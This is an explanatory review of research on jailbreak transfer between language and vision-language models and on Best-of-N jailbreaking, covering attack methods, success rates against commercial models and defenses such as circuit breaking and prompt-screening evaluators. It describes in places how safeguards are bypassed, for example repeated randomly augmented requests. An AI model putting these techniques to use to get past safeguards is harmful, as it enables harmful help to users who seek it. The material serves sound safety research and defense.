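# Jailbreak Transfer and Best-of-N Jailbreaking: Studies by Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab and Collaborators

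## Jailbreaks, transfer and the researchers involved, up to early 2024

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give harmful help its developer trained it to refuse, such as a phishing email or instructions for a weapon. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, trying elaborate scenarios until a chatbot complied. By 2023 researchers had automated the search, which made it practical to study whether a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another, and how much repeated attempts help an attacker.

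Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo of the Stanford Trustworthy AI Research (STAIR) lab worked on two 2024 studies of jailbreaks. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) found that images optimised to jailbreak one vision-language model rarely work on another. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found that repeatedly sending a harmful request, with random changes each time, gets past the safeguards of leading models.

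Safeguards are measures meant to stop a language model from giving harmful help, and they include refusal training and screening classifiers. A language model learns to predict text from a vast sample of the internet, which contains plenty of objectionable material, so without further training it will often produce such material on request. In refusal training, developers train the model on example replies, or on judgements of its own replies, until it declines such requests. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A screening classifier is a separate program that leaves the weights unchanged. It checks the user's message before the model receives it, or the reply before the user sees it, and blocks what it scores as harmful.

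Google's Gemini service had an optional safety filter. Hughes and colleagues turned it off, reasoning that anyone intent on misuse would do the same, so their Gemini results describe the model without that filter. Outsiders can't turn off the filters on most commercial chatbots, and when an attack fails, they often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it.

An attacker's options also depend on their access to the model. White-box access includes the model's weights, which Meta, for example, publishes for its Llama models. With the weights, an attacker can compute gradients, which measure how much each small change to the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen reply, and use them to guide the search for a jailbreak. Black-box access allows only sending inputs and reading outputs, which is roughly what a customer of ChatGPT or Claude gets. This is enough for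 Best-of-N jailbreaking. Gradient methods need the weights, so they threaten a closed commercial model only if an attack developed on an open model also works on it.

A jailbreak's reach depends on two properties, universality and transfer, and it can have either without the other. A universal jailbreak is a single input that gets one model to comply with many different harmful requests. For example, a string of odd characters is universal to some extent if adding it to a prompt gets a chatbot both to write a phishing email and to answer a question about burglary. A jailbreak transfers if it was built against one model and also works on another, as when someone works out a string on Llama 2 at home and then uses it successfully on ChatGPT.

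### Text jailbreaks that transferred, and an early doubt

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues drew attention to jailbreak transfer with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They appended a suffix of mostly meaningless text to a harmful request. They used gradients to find promising replacements for pieces of the suffix, and kept those that made an open model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, because a model that begins this way tends to go on to answer the request.

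Optimising one suffix over 25 harmful requests at once made it universal. The suffix built against Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot with seven billion parameters, worked on that model for 98 of 100 other harmful requests. A suffix built the same way against Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had more thorough refusal training, worked for 84.

To find suffixes that would transfer, Zou and colleagues optimised them jointly against four open models, two sizes of Vicuna and two of a similar chatbot, Guanaco. They then tried the suffixes on commercial models with 388 further requests. The measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set for which at least one attempt succeeds.

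| Commercial model | Request alone | One suffix, built on Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

People tend to remember the last column, but it reflects repeated attempts as well as transfer, since a request counts as answered if any suffix in the collection worked. The PaLM 2 figures use an even looser standard, because the team sampled eight replies each time and looked for one harmful reply among them. The middle column shows more fairly what one transferred suffix could do, and its results are striking for every model of the five except Claude 2.

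Two results from the same experiments hinted that transfer might depend on how similar the models are. The GPT models were among the more vulnerable, and Zou and colleagues suggested this was because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Success on the commercial models also rose through the first half of the search and then began to fall, while the suffix kept fitting the open models slightly better, which looks like overfitting to the open models.

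In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, published in April 2024, Meade, Patel and Reddy cast doubt on the earlier transfer results. (Their title uses "universal" for success across models, which is called transfer here.) They reran the method on the combinations of source models whose suffixes had transferred best, three times for each combination, and tested the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. They counted only the increase in harmful replies that the suffix caused, so requests the model would have answered anyway did not count as successes. They used a classifier to judge the replies, and said the earlier work had relied on string matching.

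Suffixes transferred inconsistently between models. Some carried over to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Suffixes built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and those built on the larger model failed on the smaller one. Even a direct white-box attack on the larger model raised harmful replies by only four percentage points on average.

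Meade and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how the models were trained to refuse. Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling had gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model towards replies that people, or a model standing in for them, rate higher. Vicuna and Koala had only learned to imitate example replies. Models trained this way refuse plainly worded harmful requests quite often, and so look safe, but suffixes quickly got them to comply. On these weaker models a suffix usually worked for new kinds of harmful request too, so universality, in the sense used here, was more reliable than transfer.

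Meade and colleagues do not dispute Zou and colleagues' finding that transferable suffixes exist, but they argue that most runs of the method fail to find a good one, and that a suffix from a single set of source models does not carry over to most other models. These failures may not matter to an attacker who can repeat the search and keep the best suffix, but they matter a good deal to anyone trying to predict whether the next model is exposed. Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 and saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put little weight on either result, because OpenAI could have patched its models in the meantime and nobody outside the company knew what filters it ran. That concern is reasonable, since Zou and colleagues had shown their preliminary findings to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

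In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) still treat transfer between language models as well established. The group includes Zico Kolter, who co-developed the 2023 attack. In their view, the field lacked a rigorous account of when and why transfer happens.

### Vision-language models and the case for expecting transfer

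A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. GPT-4V, Claude 3 and Gemini brought this ability to commercial chatbots in 2023 and early 2024. Their makers don't publish the designs, but open VLMs commonly have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, lists of numbers that capture its content. A connector, often a small neural network, converts those vectors into the kind the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors together with the user's text and writes the reply.

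VLM developers usually start with an existing encoder and language model, then train them to work together. LLaVA, a widely used open VLM, combines the language model Vicuna with an encoder called CLIP, and MiniGPT-4 combines Vicuna with a related encoder. One common method trains the connector first, then the connector and language model together. A shorter method trains both together from the start, and it performed just as well in experiments for Prismatic, a large family of open VLMs.

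Further training on harmless material sometimes weakens a language model's refusals, and earlier work had found this happening when language models were made into vision-language models (VLMs). Schaeffer and colleagues list eleven open VLMs and VLM families, including BLIP and Prismatic, none of which had received safety training as a VLM.

They expected image jailbreaks to transfer, partly because of a decade of work on image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. Slight changes to the pixels can make a classifier give the wrong label. In 2016, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow were among those who showed that an attacker can work out such changes on one classifier and use them against another whose weights the attacker can't access. The text suffixes of 2023 seemed to transfer between chatbots in the same way. Several groups had also already shown that optimised images could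 make white-box VLMs give harmful or otherwise unwanted replies.

Images also seemed easier to use for attacks than text. Text is made of discrete tokens, so a search has to jump from one to another, and some researchers reported in 2023 that automatic search had not given them a reliable text attack. Pixel values can change in much finer steps, and there are far more of them to adjust. If image jailbreaks transferred as the text suffixes had, anyone with an open VLM could have used it to prepare an image and then uploaded that image to a commercial chatbot.

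The evidence for transfer was weaker than it looked, though. An image jailbreak has to make a model write a usable answer to a harmful question, or to many such questions if it is universal, whereas an attack on a classifier only has to change one label. White-box attacks on open VLMs were easy because those models had little safety training. The few direct tests of transfer between VLMs had conflicting results. Qi and colleagues found that their images made other models' replies more toxic but did not fully jailbreak them. Bailey and colleagues optimised images against two VLMs at once, for purposes other than jailbreaking, and could not get them to transfer. In early 2024, Niu and colleagues claimed that their image jailbreaks did transfer.

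These studies were hard to compare because they defined a successful attack differently, and some did not report how often a model would have complied without the image. Most also tested the same few VLMs, often built on older language models. Schaeffer and colleagues set out to test more than 40 VLMs with one method. Luke Bailey and Scott Emmons, two of the researchers who had seen transfer fail, joined them.

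### The researchers

STAIR (Stanford Trustworthy AI Research) belongs to Stanford's computer science department. Stanford RegLab's profile *Sanmi Koyejo* describes the lab's leader as an assistant professor and a co-founder of the company Virtue AI. In *Research Topics*, the lab says it aims to develop "measurement-theoretic foundations for trustworthy AI systems". This means it studies what tests of AI measure and how far one can rely on them. It groups its work under measurement, trustworthy AI in society (fairness, privacy and learning from human preferences), and applications such as healthcare.

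Jailbreaking is a side topic in that programme. The lab's August 2025 selection of its papers includes neither of the 2024 studies, but under predictability and scaling laws it lists a later analysis of why success grows so regularly with repeated attempts.

Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's team page lists Schaeffer and Brando Miranda, two of the image study's authors, as PhD students. In 2023 they and Koyejo won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for arguing that sudden jumps in language models' abilities may come from the choice of metric. Schaeffer's work with Anthropic on jailbreaks began outside the two studies. Schaeffer's *Publications* page includes *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a 2024 paper with Ethan Perez, Mrinank Sharma and others. It found that filling a long prompt with examples of compliance weakens refusals along a power law, a curve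 that becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

The image study has sixteen authors, five of them at Stanford. Schaeffer is first author, and Schaeffer and Perez are the corresponding authors. Perez, Sharma and Joe Benton worked at Anthropic. John Hughes, Henry Sleight and Rajashree Agrawal listed Constellation as their affiliation. Constellation created and ran the Astra Fellowship, which the authors thank. The rest were independent or at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. Schaeffer and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in July 2024 and published it the following year at ICLR, another of the field's main conferences.

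Stanford had a smaller part in the Best-of-N paper, contributing two of the ten authors. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Hughes, Sara Price and Aengus Lynch jointly led the project and the experiments. Hughes wrote the first proposal and led the forecasting of success rates. Price led development of the software for running audio and vision models, and Lynch led the work on text requests and on combining Best-of-N with other attacks. Erik Jones of Anthropic and Schaeffer advised and helped with the power-law analysis, while Koyejo gave feedback on the paper. Perez advised during the first half of the project, and Sharma was the main supervisor during the second.

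Several of the junior researchers came through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors for twelve weeks in Berkeley, with an optional extension in London. MATS lists Dan Valentine and James Chua as its fellows on the image study by Schaeffer and colleagues, and Price and Lynch as its fellows on the Best-of-N study by Hughes and colleagues. Anthropic funded Valentine and Chua's work on the image study and gave funding and computing credits to the three leaders of the Best-of-N study, which targeted Anthropic's own Claude models, among others.

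## Image jailbreaks that fail to transfer, and the later explanation, 2024 to 2026

Schaeffer and colleagues titled the July 2024 preprint of their image study *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?* They changed this to the present title, which describes the result better, before presenting the study at ICLR.

Most of the 40-odd VLMs came from the Prismatic family, whose members combine different vision encoders, language models and training data. This let the team test whether attacks transferred better between VLMs that shared any one of these components. To include newer language models, the team built 18 VLMs by pairing six language models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, with three choices of vision encoder.

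Each attack started from random noise or an ordinary picture. The team used gradients to adjust the pixels so that the model became more likely to give prepared harmful replies to a set of harmful requests, then tested the image on requests they had kept out of the search. Claude 3 Opus scored the replies on whether they would help someone do harm, so nonsense or mere rudeness scored low. The team compared these scores with those for the starting image, because many open VLMs answer some harmful requests without an attack.

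The researchers attacked 30 VLMs one at a time and jailbroke all of them. Each image was universal for its own model, and refusal training in the underlying language model did not noticeably slow the attack. The same image had little or no effect on other VLMs, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model. The starting picture and the set of requests made no difference to transfer.

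Optimising against several models at once had helped text suffixes transfer in 2023, so the team tried it with images, using three groups of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight VLMs in its group and none outside it. Oddly, jailbreaking eight models together took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. Many different images must therefore work on any given set of VLMs, so the search did not have to find a weakness that all VLMs share.

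### Tests on near-twins

The team then tried conditions in which transfer should be easy. They used VLMs that began with the same encoder, language model and random connector weights, and differed in one detail of their later training.

The attack still partly worked on models trained with extra data. An image built against a VLM trained on one dataset raised the harmfulness score of three nearly identical models, trained on that dataset plus others, from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The attacked model's score reached about 87.5%.

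Further training on the same data weakened the attack. The team attacked a VLM after one pass through its training data, then tested the image on copies of the same model saved later in training. Transfer was best after another quarter or half pass and weaker after that. By the end of the third pass the score was about 40%, compared with roughly 30% without an attack. That difference may be due to chance, since the team saw scores for many VLMs vary by ten percentage points because of randomness in sampling replies.

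Images built to jailbreak a VLM whose connector and language model were trained together from the start did not transfer at all to a nearly identical VLM whose connector was first trained alone. That extra stage amounts to starting the joint training with a different connector. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore suspected that transfer depends heavily on how a VLM feeds the encoder's output into its language model.

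Finally, they chose one of the highly similar models as the target and attacked one, two or eight of the others. Transfer improved as they attacked more models, and with eight the target's score came close to the highest possible. The VLM with the separately trained connector was again the exception, resisting even when they attacked eight. An outsider is unlikely to have eight models so similar to a closed commercial one, so the experiment is more useful as a clue to the cause than as a warning of a practical attack. The team also acknowledged having no mathematical definition of "highly similar".

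### A first conjecture, and two other studies

In 2024 they suggested that the jailbreaks failed to transfer because an image gives the search too much freedom. A 20-token suffix drawn from a vocabulary of up to 160,000 tokens allows roughly 10^100 combinations. An image of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, allows roughly 10^2,000,000. If so, most images that jailbreak a VLM would exploit quirks of that VLM, and requiring them to work on eight VLMs would rule out too few of them. This fits how easily the attacks on groups of VLMs succeeded. But it can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on image classifiers also search a vast number of pixel combinations, and they do transfer.

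Schaeffer and colleagues said their serious efforts to find transfer attacks on VLMs had mostly failed, but that they were not claiming such attacks don't exist. Limited computing power had kept them from trying more sophisticated attacks, and they thought a better search or tighter constraints on the image might change the result.

Schaeffer's team suspected that scoring explained the transfer Niu and colleagues had reported on one of the same sets of requests. Niu and colleagues counted any reply that did not open with a stock refusal as a success, even nonsense, and did not report how often the target models complied without the image. When Schaeffer's team took a published example of successful transfer and sent the same request to the same model with no image, they got almost the same reply. This was only one example, but the success rate reported for that model, about 25%, was also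 close to what the team usually saw without any attack.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), a separate group at Meta and ETH Zurich, ran into the same failure to transfer in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*. They attacked Chameleon, an early-fusion model. Such models convert images and text into one shared set of tokens and learn from both from the beginning, so they have no connector joining two ready-made parts. The group's best universal images jailbroke the smaller Chameleon model on 72.5% of 80 test requests but the larger one on none. On LLaVA-1.6, a VLM with a connector, the images raised success from 8.8% to 10%, which is one more request out of 80. Text suffixes transferred erratically, since one built on the same Chameleon model as the images reached 41.3% on LLaVA-1.6, but another, optimised on more requests, did worse than no attack.

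### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

In October 2025 a group led by Isha Gupta of ETH Zurich, with Schaeffer, Koyejo, Joshua Kazdan and Ken Ziyu Liu at Stanford, proposed a more general explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They distinguish between attacks that alter the input, such as a text, which every model receives in the same form, and attacks that alter a model's internal representation of the input, which is a vector of numbers. They argue that attacks on inputs can transfer between models, but that attacks on representations don't unless the models' representations are geometrically aligned or have some other property in common.

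They first prove this for a simple case, a network that computes f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input x, a vector of H numbers, and w is a vector of weights that turns the representation into a single output. A second network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the output weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel out, so both networks give the same output for every input, although they represent it differently.

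If an attacker adds a small change δ to the input, both outputs become f(x + δ) because the networks compute the same function, so the attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker adds δ to the representation instead, the first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ). These changes are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, which an arbitrary Q need not satisfy. For example, when H is 2 and Q is a quarter turn, the change that most harms the first network has no effect on the second.

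To study the typical case, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation or reflection and picked the δ of a given length that harms the first network most. The transfer ratio, the harm to the second network divided by the harm to the first, then equals the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. The ratio is negative half the time, meaning the attack pushes the second network in the opposite direction from the one the attacker wants. Its average absolute value is about √(2/(πH)), or 1.2% for H = 4,096, the value in several language models with seven or eight billion parameters.

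The average size of the transferred effect shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√H, but the chance of strong transfer falls exponentially with H. For H = 4,096, the proof gives a chance below three in a billion that the second network's output moves at least a tenth as much as the first's, in either direction.

The part of the proof about inputs is true almost by definition, since any input that breaks one network must also break another that computes the same function. Real models compute different functions, so the proof does not explain why text jailbreaks transfer between some of them and not others. The part about representations is more informative because it shows that an attack on representations can fail to transfer even between models that behave identically.

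### The experiments on trained models

Gupta and colleagues began by training ten image classifiers of the same design on the same pictures, with different random starting weights. They then looked for a single change, either to the pixels or to the representation at an inner layer, that would make the classifiers mistake one kind of object for another. Pixel changes worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers not used in the search. Inner-layer changes mostly failed on those classifiers, apart from some success at the first layer, where the representations may not yet have diverged much. Attacking up to seven classifiers at once didn't help.

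For language models, the team used soft prompts, which are vectors placed before a request as if they were words, though they match no actual words. The team optimised soft prompts against eight models and tried each one on other models with vectors of the same length. Almost none made another model's replies more harmful. This test has two weaknesses. The soft prompts were unreliable even on the models they were built for, and their results varied widely over five runs. The team also took its comparison from text suffixes that Zou and colleagues had published in 2023 for different models, rather than running a text attack on these eight.

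Soft prompts did transfer consistently when the models were more closely related. In the next experiment, the team fine-tuned one small Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 models. Many soft prompts worked as well on the new model as on the original target.

Two measures of similarity suggest why. Average cosine similarity measures whether two models' vectors for the same text point in the same direction. It was above 0.9 for every pair of related models and below 0.05 for independently developed ones. CKA compares the overall pattern of the vectors and ignores rotation. It was above 0.99 for the related models, but some independent pairs also came close to 0.99. Evidently, two models' vectors can form much the same pattern and still point in different directions, as in the proof when Q is a rotation.

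### Why an image counts as an attack on a representation

Applying this to VLMs takes an extra step, because an image file, like text, can be given unchanged to different models. Gupta and colleagues focus on what the language model inside the VLM receives. That model was trained on text, and it receives an image only as the connector's output. Those vectors are more like a disturbance of its internal state than like text input. Each VLM has its own connector, so the same pixels disturb each language model differently.

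The explanation would be circular if the only reason to call image attacks representation attacks were that they don't transfer. The group tested it in three ways that reduce this risk.

The researchers first ran text attacks on 16 Prismatic VLMs, from the family in which image jailbreaks had failed to transfer. They optimised each suffix against two VLMs and tried it on the other 14, with no image. Success rates on the other 14 ranged from 0% to 100%. They tended to be higher when the VLMs shared a language model, while sharing a vision encoder made little difference. These VLMs are therefore not inherently resistant to transferred attacks.

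Next they compared how different VLMs represented 100 ordinary images. Just after the connector, no pair had similar representations. By the last layer of the language model, representations were again highly similar among VLMs with the same language model. The VLMs therefore seem to diverge at the connector, as the 2024 results for the nearly identical VLM with the separately trained connector had suggested.

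They then took the vectors that a connector produces for an image and optimised a change to them using the language model alone. This attack did transfer, but nobody could upload it to a chatbot as a picture because it alters numbers inside the model. The result also seems to conflict with the failure of soft prompts, which enter a language model at the same point. The most likely explanation is that Prismatic VLMs often have closely related language models (Vicuna 1.5, for instance, is a fine-tuned Llama 2), whereas the soft prompts had to transfer between independent ones.

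Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation, that their soft prompts were unstable, and that their similarity measures are rough and may not predict transfer for a given pair of models. Because they studied only VLMs with connectors, they suggest but don't show that Chameleon's images failed for the same reason. They also note that the 2024 studies sought universal jailbreaks, which may be unusually brittle, and can't say how much that contributed to the failures.

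Evidence from text jailbreaks makes the division less sharp, because similar representations also help attacks on inputs transfer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open language models. Prompts that worked strongly on one model were more likely to work on another if the two represented harmless prompts similarly, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. When they trained one model to imitate another, the two became more similar and jailbreaks transferred better. The difference between text and images may be that language models are usually similar enough for some text attacks to transfer, while connectors are not similar enough for most image attacks to do so.

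VLMs' protection against transferred image jailbreaks may be temporary. Some researchers think that models' representations converge as the models grow, and Gupta and colleagues note that attacks on representations might then begin to transfer widely. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) present evidence against the strong form of the convergence idea. They found that representations of images and text differ in ways that come from the data, which greater scale should not remove. This evidence bears only indirectly on jailbreak transfer, because they compared images with text, while an attacker would need two VLMs to represent the same image similarly.

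### Later reports of transfer

Several groups have since reported image attacks that transfer. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2025), Hu and colleagues reported success against models whose weights they did not use. Gupta and colleagues classify these attacks as targeted, meaning each image is designed to produce a particular outcome. These attacks therefore leave the finding about universal jailbreaks largely unchanged.

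*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, ICLR 2026) comes much closer to contradicting the finding that image jailbreaks fail to transfer. A single image built on one open VLM raised average jailbreak success on five others from 6% to 52% on a standard set of requests, and on three small commercial models from 20% to 32%.

Part of that gain came from the wording sent with the image. On LLaVA 1.6, which has weak safeguards, the wording alone succeeded 91% of the time and the image added almost nothing. On GLM-4.1V, the wording alone succeeded 2% of the time, and adding the image raised this to 30%. The universal image jailbreak therefore transferred between VLMs from different developers, a result that Schaeffer and colleagues had looked for and not found.

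The 2024 result still holds for the kind of attack it tested. Cui and colleagues ran two earlier image attacks on the same five open models, and on average neither did better than no attack. They attribute this to overfitting to the source model, which is close to the 2024 conjecture about too much freedom. They think their own image works through features that different VLMs recognise in similar ways. If they are right, an image can sometimes act as a shared input, and a different connector makes transfer harder but does not always prevent it. The evidence on commercial models is weaker because the gains were modest, the models were small ones such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4.1 nano, and the team left out the most harmful requests.

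Two reports from October 2026 concern newer commercial models, but neither shows transfer in the sense studied in 2024. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, report image jailbreaks that work on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their attack uses the target models' responses. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes images that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all misdescribe, such as a panda they describe as a dog. These errors are like those caused by older attacks on classifiers and are not jailbreaks.

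*FusionAudit* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift among open VLMs from separate parts joined by a connector to designs that mix visual and textual information throughout the language model. Seven of the 18 open VLMs it examined had the newer design. An explanation based on the connector may not apply to them. Transfer also failed on Chameleon, an early but limited precedent for these models.

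## Best-of-N jailbreaking and the safeguards tested against it, from December 2024

Poor transfer protects a closed model only from attacks prepared on other models, but Best-of-N jailbreaking targets the closed model directly. A program randomly changes the form of a harmful request and sends it to the closed model, and a second model grades the reply. If the reply is harmless, the program makes a new random change to the original request and tries again, until it succeeds or reaches a preset number of attempts, N. It doesn't use failed attempts to choose later changes.

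These random changes, called augmentations, leave the request's meaning recognisable. For text, Hughes and colleagues shuffled letters within words, capitalised letters at random and altered a few characters. For audio, they recorded people reading the requests aloud, then varied the speed, pitch, volume and background sound. For images, they wrote the request inside a picture and varied its lettering, colours and layout. Unlike the optimised images that failed to transfer, these pictures contain a request that a person can read, and they can be made without computing gradients.

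The team used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing safeguards. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request with text and 7,200 with images or audio. GPT-4o graded the replies. Over that many attempts, even a grader that rarely errs will sometimes mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one, so the team filtered out common false alarms, such as replies that only restated the request, and checked every remaining flagged reply by hand. They counted a reply as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if it was incomplete. They describe most successes as comprehensive.

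The checking probably made some results too low. The program stopped trying a request after the first flagged reply, even if that reply was later found to be a false alarm. Hughes and colleagues attribute an apparent levelling-off in the results for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to this.

The table gives attack success rates for one leading model from each of three companies. OpenAI's audio result comes from a version of GPT-4o built for spoken conversation.

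| Model | Text, 10,000 attempts | Images, 7,200 attempts | Audio, 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | No audio input |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

When the team sent each of the 159 requests once, in plain text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with one (0.6%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro with none. With 100 attempts per request, rather than 10,000, the method succeeded on 41% of requests to Sonnet and 50% of requests to GPT-4o, the latter at a cost of $9. Successes on the Gemini models generally took more attempts. Only 22% to 30% of the eventual successes on them came within the first 100 attempts, compared with 53% to 71% on the Claude and GPT models.

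Image attacks succeeded less often than text attacks on every model that accepted both. Images were given fewer attempts, but that doesn't explain the gap, since text attacks limited to 7,200 attempts still succeeded on 87% of requests to GPT-4o. Audio attacks weren't consistently less successful than text, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was about ten percentage points more vulnerable to speech than to text.

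These figures describe models from 2024, which their developers have since replaced. Hughes and colleagues' 2025 NeurIPS version of the paper keeps the same headline rates and reports that the method also worked on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. In a comment on the post announcing the original paper, Hughes reported a 69.2% success rate on the smaller o1-mini after 3,000 attempts, compared with nearly 90% on GPT-4o mini. Hughes thought this suggested that training a model to reason helps a bit, though the o1-mini replies had only been checked quickly by hand.

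Combining Best-of-N with other attacks sharply reduced the number of attempts needed.

### Why random changes help

A language model can give different replies to the same request. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, while at temperature 1, which Hughes and colleagues used in their main experiments, it draws according to the model's probabilities. A model that nearly always refuses a request may therefore occasionally comply, and an attacker could keep resending the request until it does.

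To measure how much the augmentations added, the team sent the plain requests repeatedly, up to 500 times. On text, augmented requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often, depending on the model. The advantage was 3.5-fold for Gemini 1.5 Pro, where augmented requests reached a 24% success rate, which implies about 7% for repeated plain requests.

The team also tested the attack at temperature 0, where a model gives almost the same reply each time. Resending an unchanged request then gained very little, but the augmented attack still worked. Its success rate on text fell by only 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus, and by 27.7 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop. Setting the temperature to 0 is therefore a weak safeguard, because the attacker can add randomness by varying the request. Audio attacks depended more on temperature. Hughes and colleagues suspect that the audio models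 filter their input heavily, which would make the augmentations less effective.

The attack does not seem to work by finding especially effective augmentations. The team found no significant relationship between the augmentations that worked and the content of the request. Models shown lists of successful and failed prompts did not identify a difference between them.

Successful prompts also often failed when the team sent them again. At temperature 1, successful text prompts worked again 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24% on GPT-4o and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The December 2024 preprint gives conflicting averages across models, from 20% to 32%, so the figures for individual models are a better guide. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the method exploits randomness rather than discovering reliable jailbreaks.

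That may understate how much the prompt matters. A repeat rate of 46% is far above the 0.6% for plain requests to the same model. Some of the difference arises because many of the successes come from the easiest requests, but some forms of a request probably work better than others. At temperature 0, individual prompts tended to either work almost every time or fail almost every time, which also suggests this. An attacker who stops at the first success gets some prompts that are effective and some that worked by chance.

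Either way, the result is much narrower than a universal jailbreak, because the attacker gets an answer to only one request and must run a new search for the next.

Some requests took more attempts than others, and the harder ones tended to be the same across models. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts each had needed, and the rankings for most pairs of models had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. The number of attempts varied much more between models than the order did. A developer could therefore use results from one model to guess which requests will succeed in the fewest attempts on another, but not how many attempts they will take.

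### Circuit breaking and Cygnet

Hughes and colleagues also attacked two systems with stronger protection than ordinary refusal training. One used circuit breaking, which Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and others had proposed earlier in 2024, a year after their work on transferable text suffixes. Circuit breaking trains a model to disrupt the internal representations behind a harmful reply as they form, and aims to prevent the reply however the attacker words the request.

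After 10,000 attempts, Best-of-N succeeded on 52% of requests to a Llama 3 model with circuit breaking, compared with 94% on a similar Llama model without it. This is a real reduction, but a safeguard that fails on half the requests is not adequate. Circuit breaking also changed which requests were hard to jailbreak. The ranking of requests by difficulty had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.5 with the rankings for other models, which the team interpreted as a sign of a different kind of protection. Hughes later added that circuit breaking also seemed to somewhat slow the rise in success rate with repeated attempts.

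The other system was Cygnet, a commercial service from the security company Gray Swan that combined circuit breaking with other, undisclosed defences. Best-of-N reached 67% on it, but only after the team had tuned the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. In most products the developer writes those instructions and users can't change them, so the higher figure doesn't show that Cygnet was weaker than circuit breaking alone.

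### Asking another model to screen the prompt

A month after the preprint appeared, a group led by Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI proposed a simpler safeguard in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). Before the main model received a prompt, a separate model read it and answered whether it sought something dangerous or looked like a jailbreak attempt. The group repeated the question five times when this evaluator was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 25 times when it was the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The system blocked the prompt if more than about a third of the answers were yes.

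The defense blocked all 1,045 successful prompts that Hughes and colleagues had released, whether it used Llama or Claude as the evaluator. Armstrong and colleagues then generated 795,000 augmented prompts and found 26,946 that jailbroke Llama 3 8B. In a random sample of 1,000 of these, the defense blocked 99.8% with the Llama evaluator and 99.9% with the Claude evaluator.

In the Llama test, Llama 3 8B was both target and evaluator. It had answered these prompts, yet it recognised nearly all of them as dangerous when asked to judge them. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's two tasks, getting an answer from the main model and getting past the evaluator. The main model has to understand a scrambled request to answer it, and if one model can understand a request, another can usually recognise it as harmful. The scrambling may even help the evaluator,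 since it looks suspicious. The Llama evaluator let through two of the 159 original, unscrambled HarmBench requests.

These results don't show how well the safeguard would work against an attacker who adapts to it. Every prompt came from a search against a model without the evaluator, so nobody had looked for prompts that could get past both the model and the evaluator. The group's estimate that the evaluator would make the attack about 500 times harder was a projection from the blocking rates.

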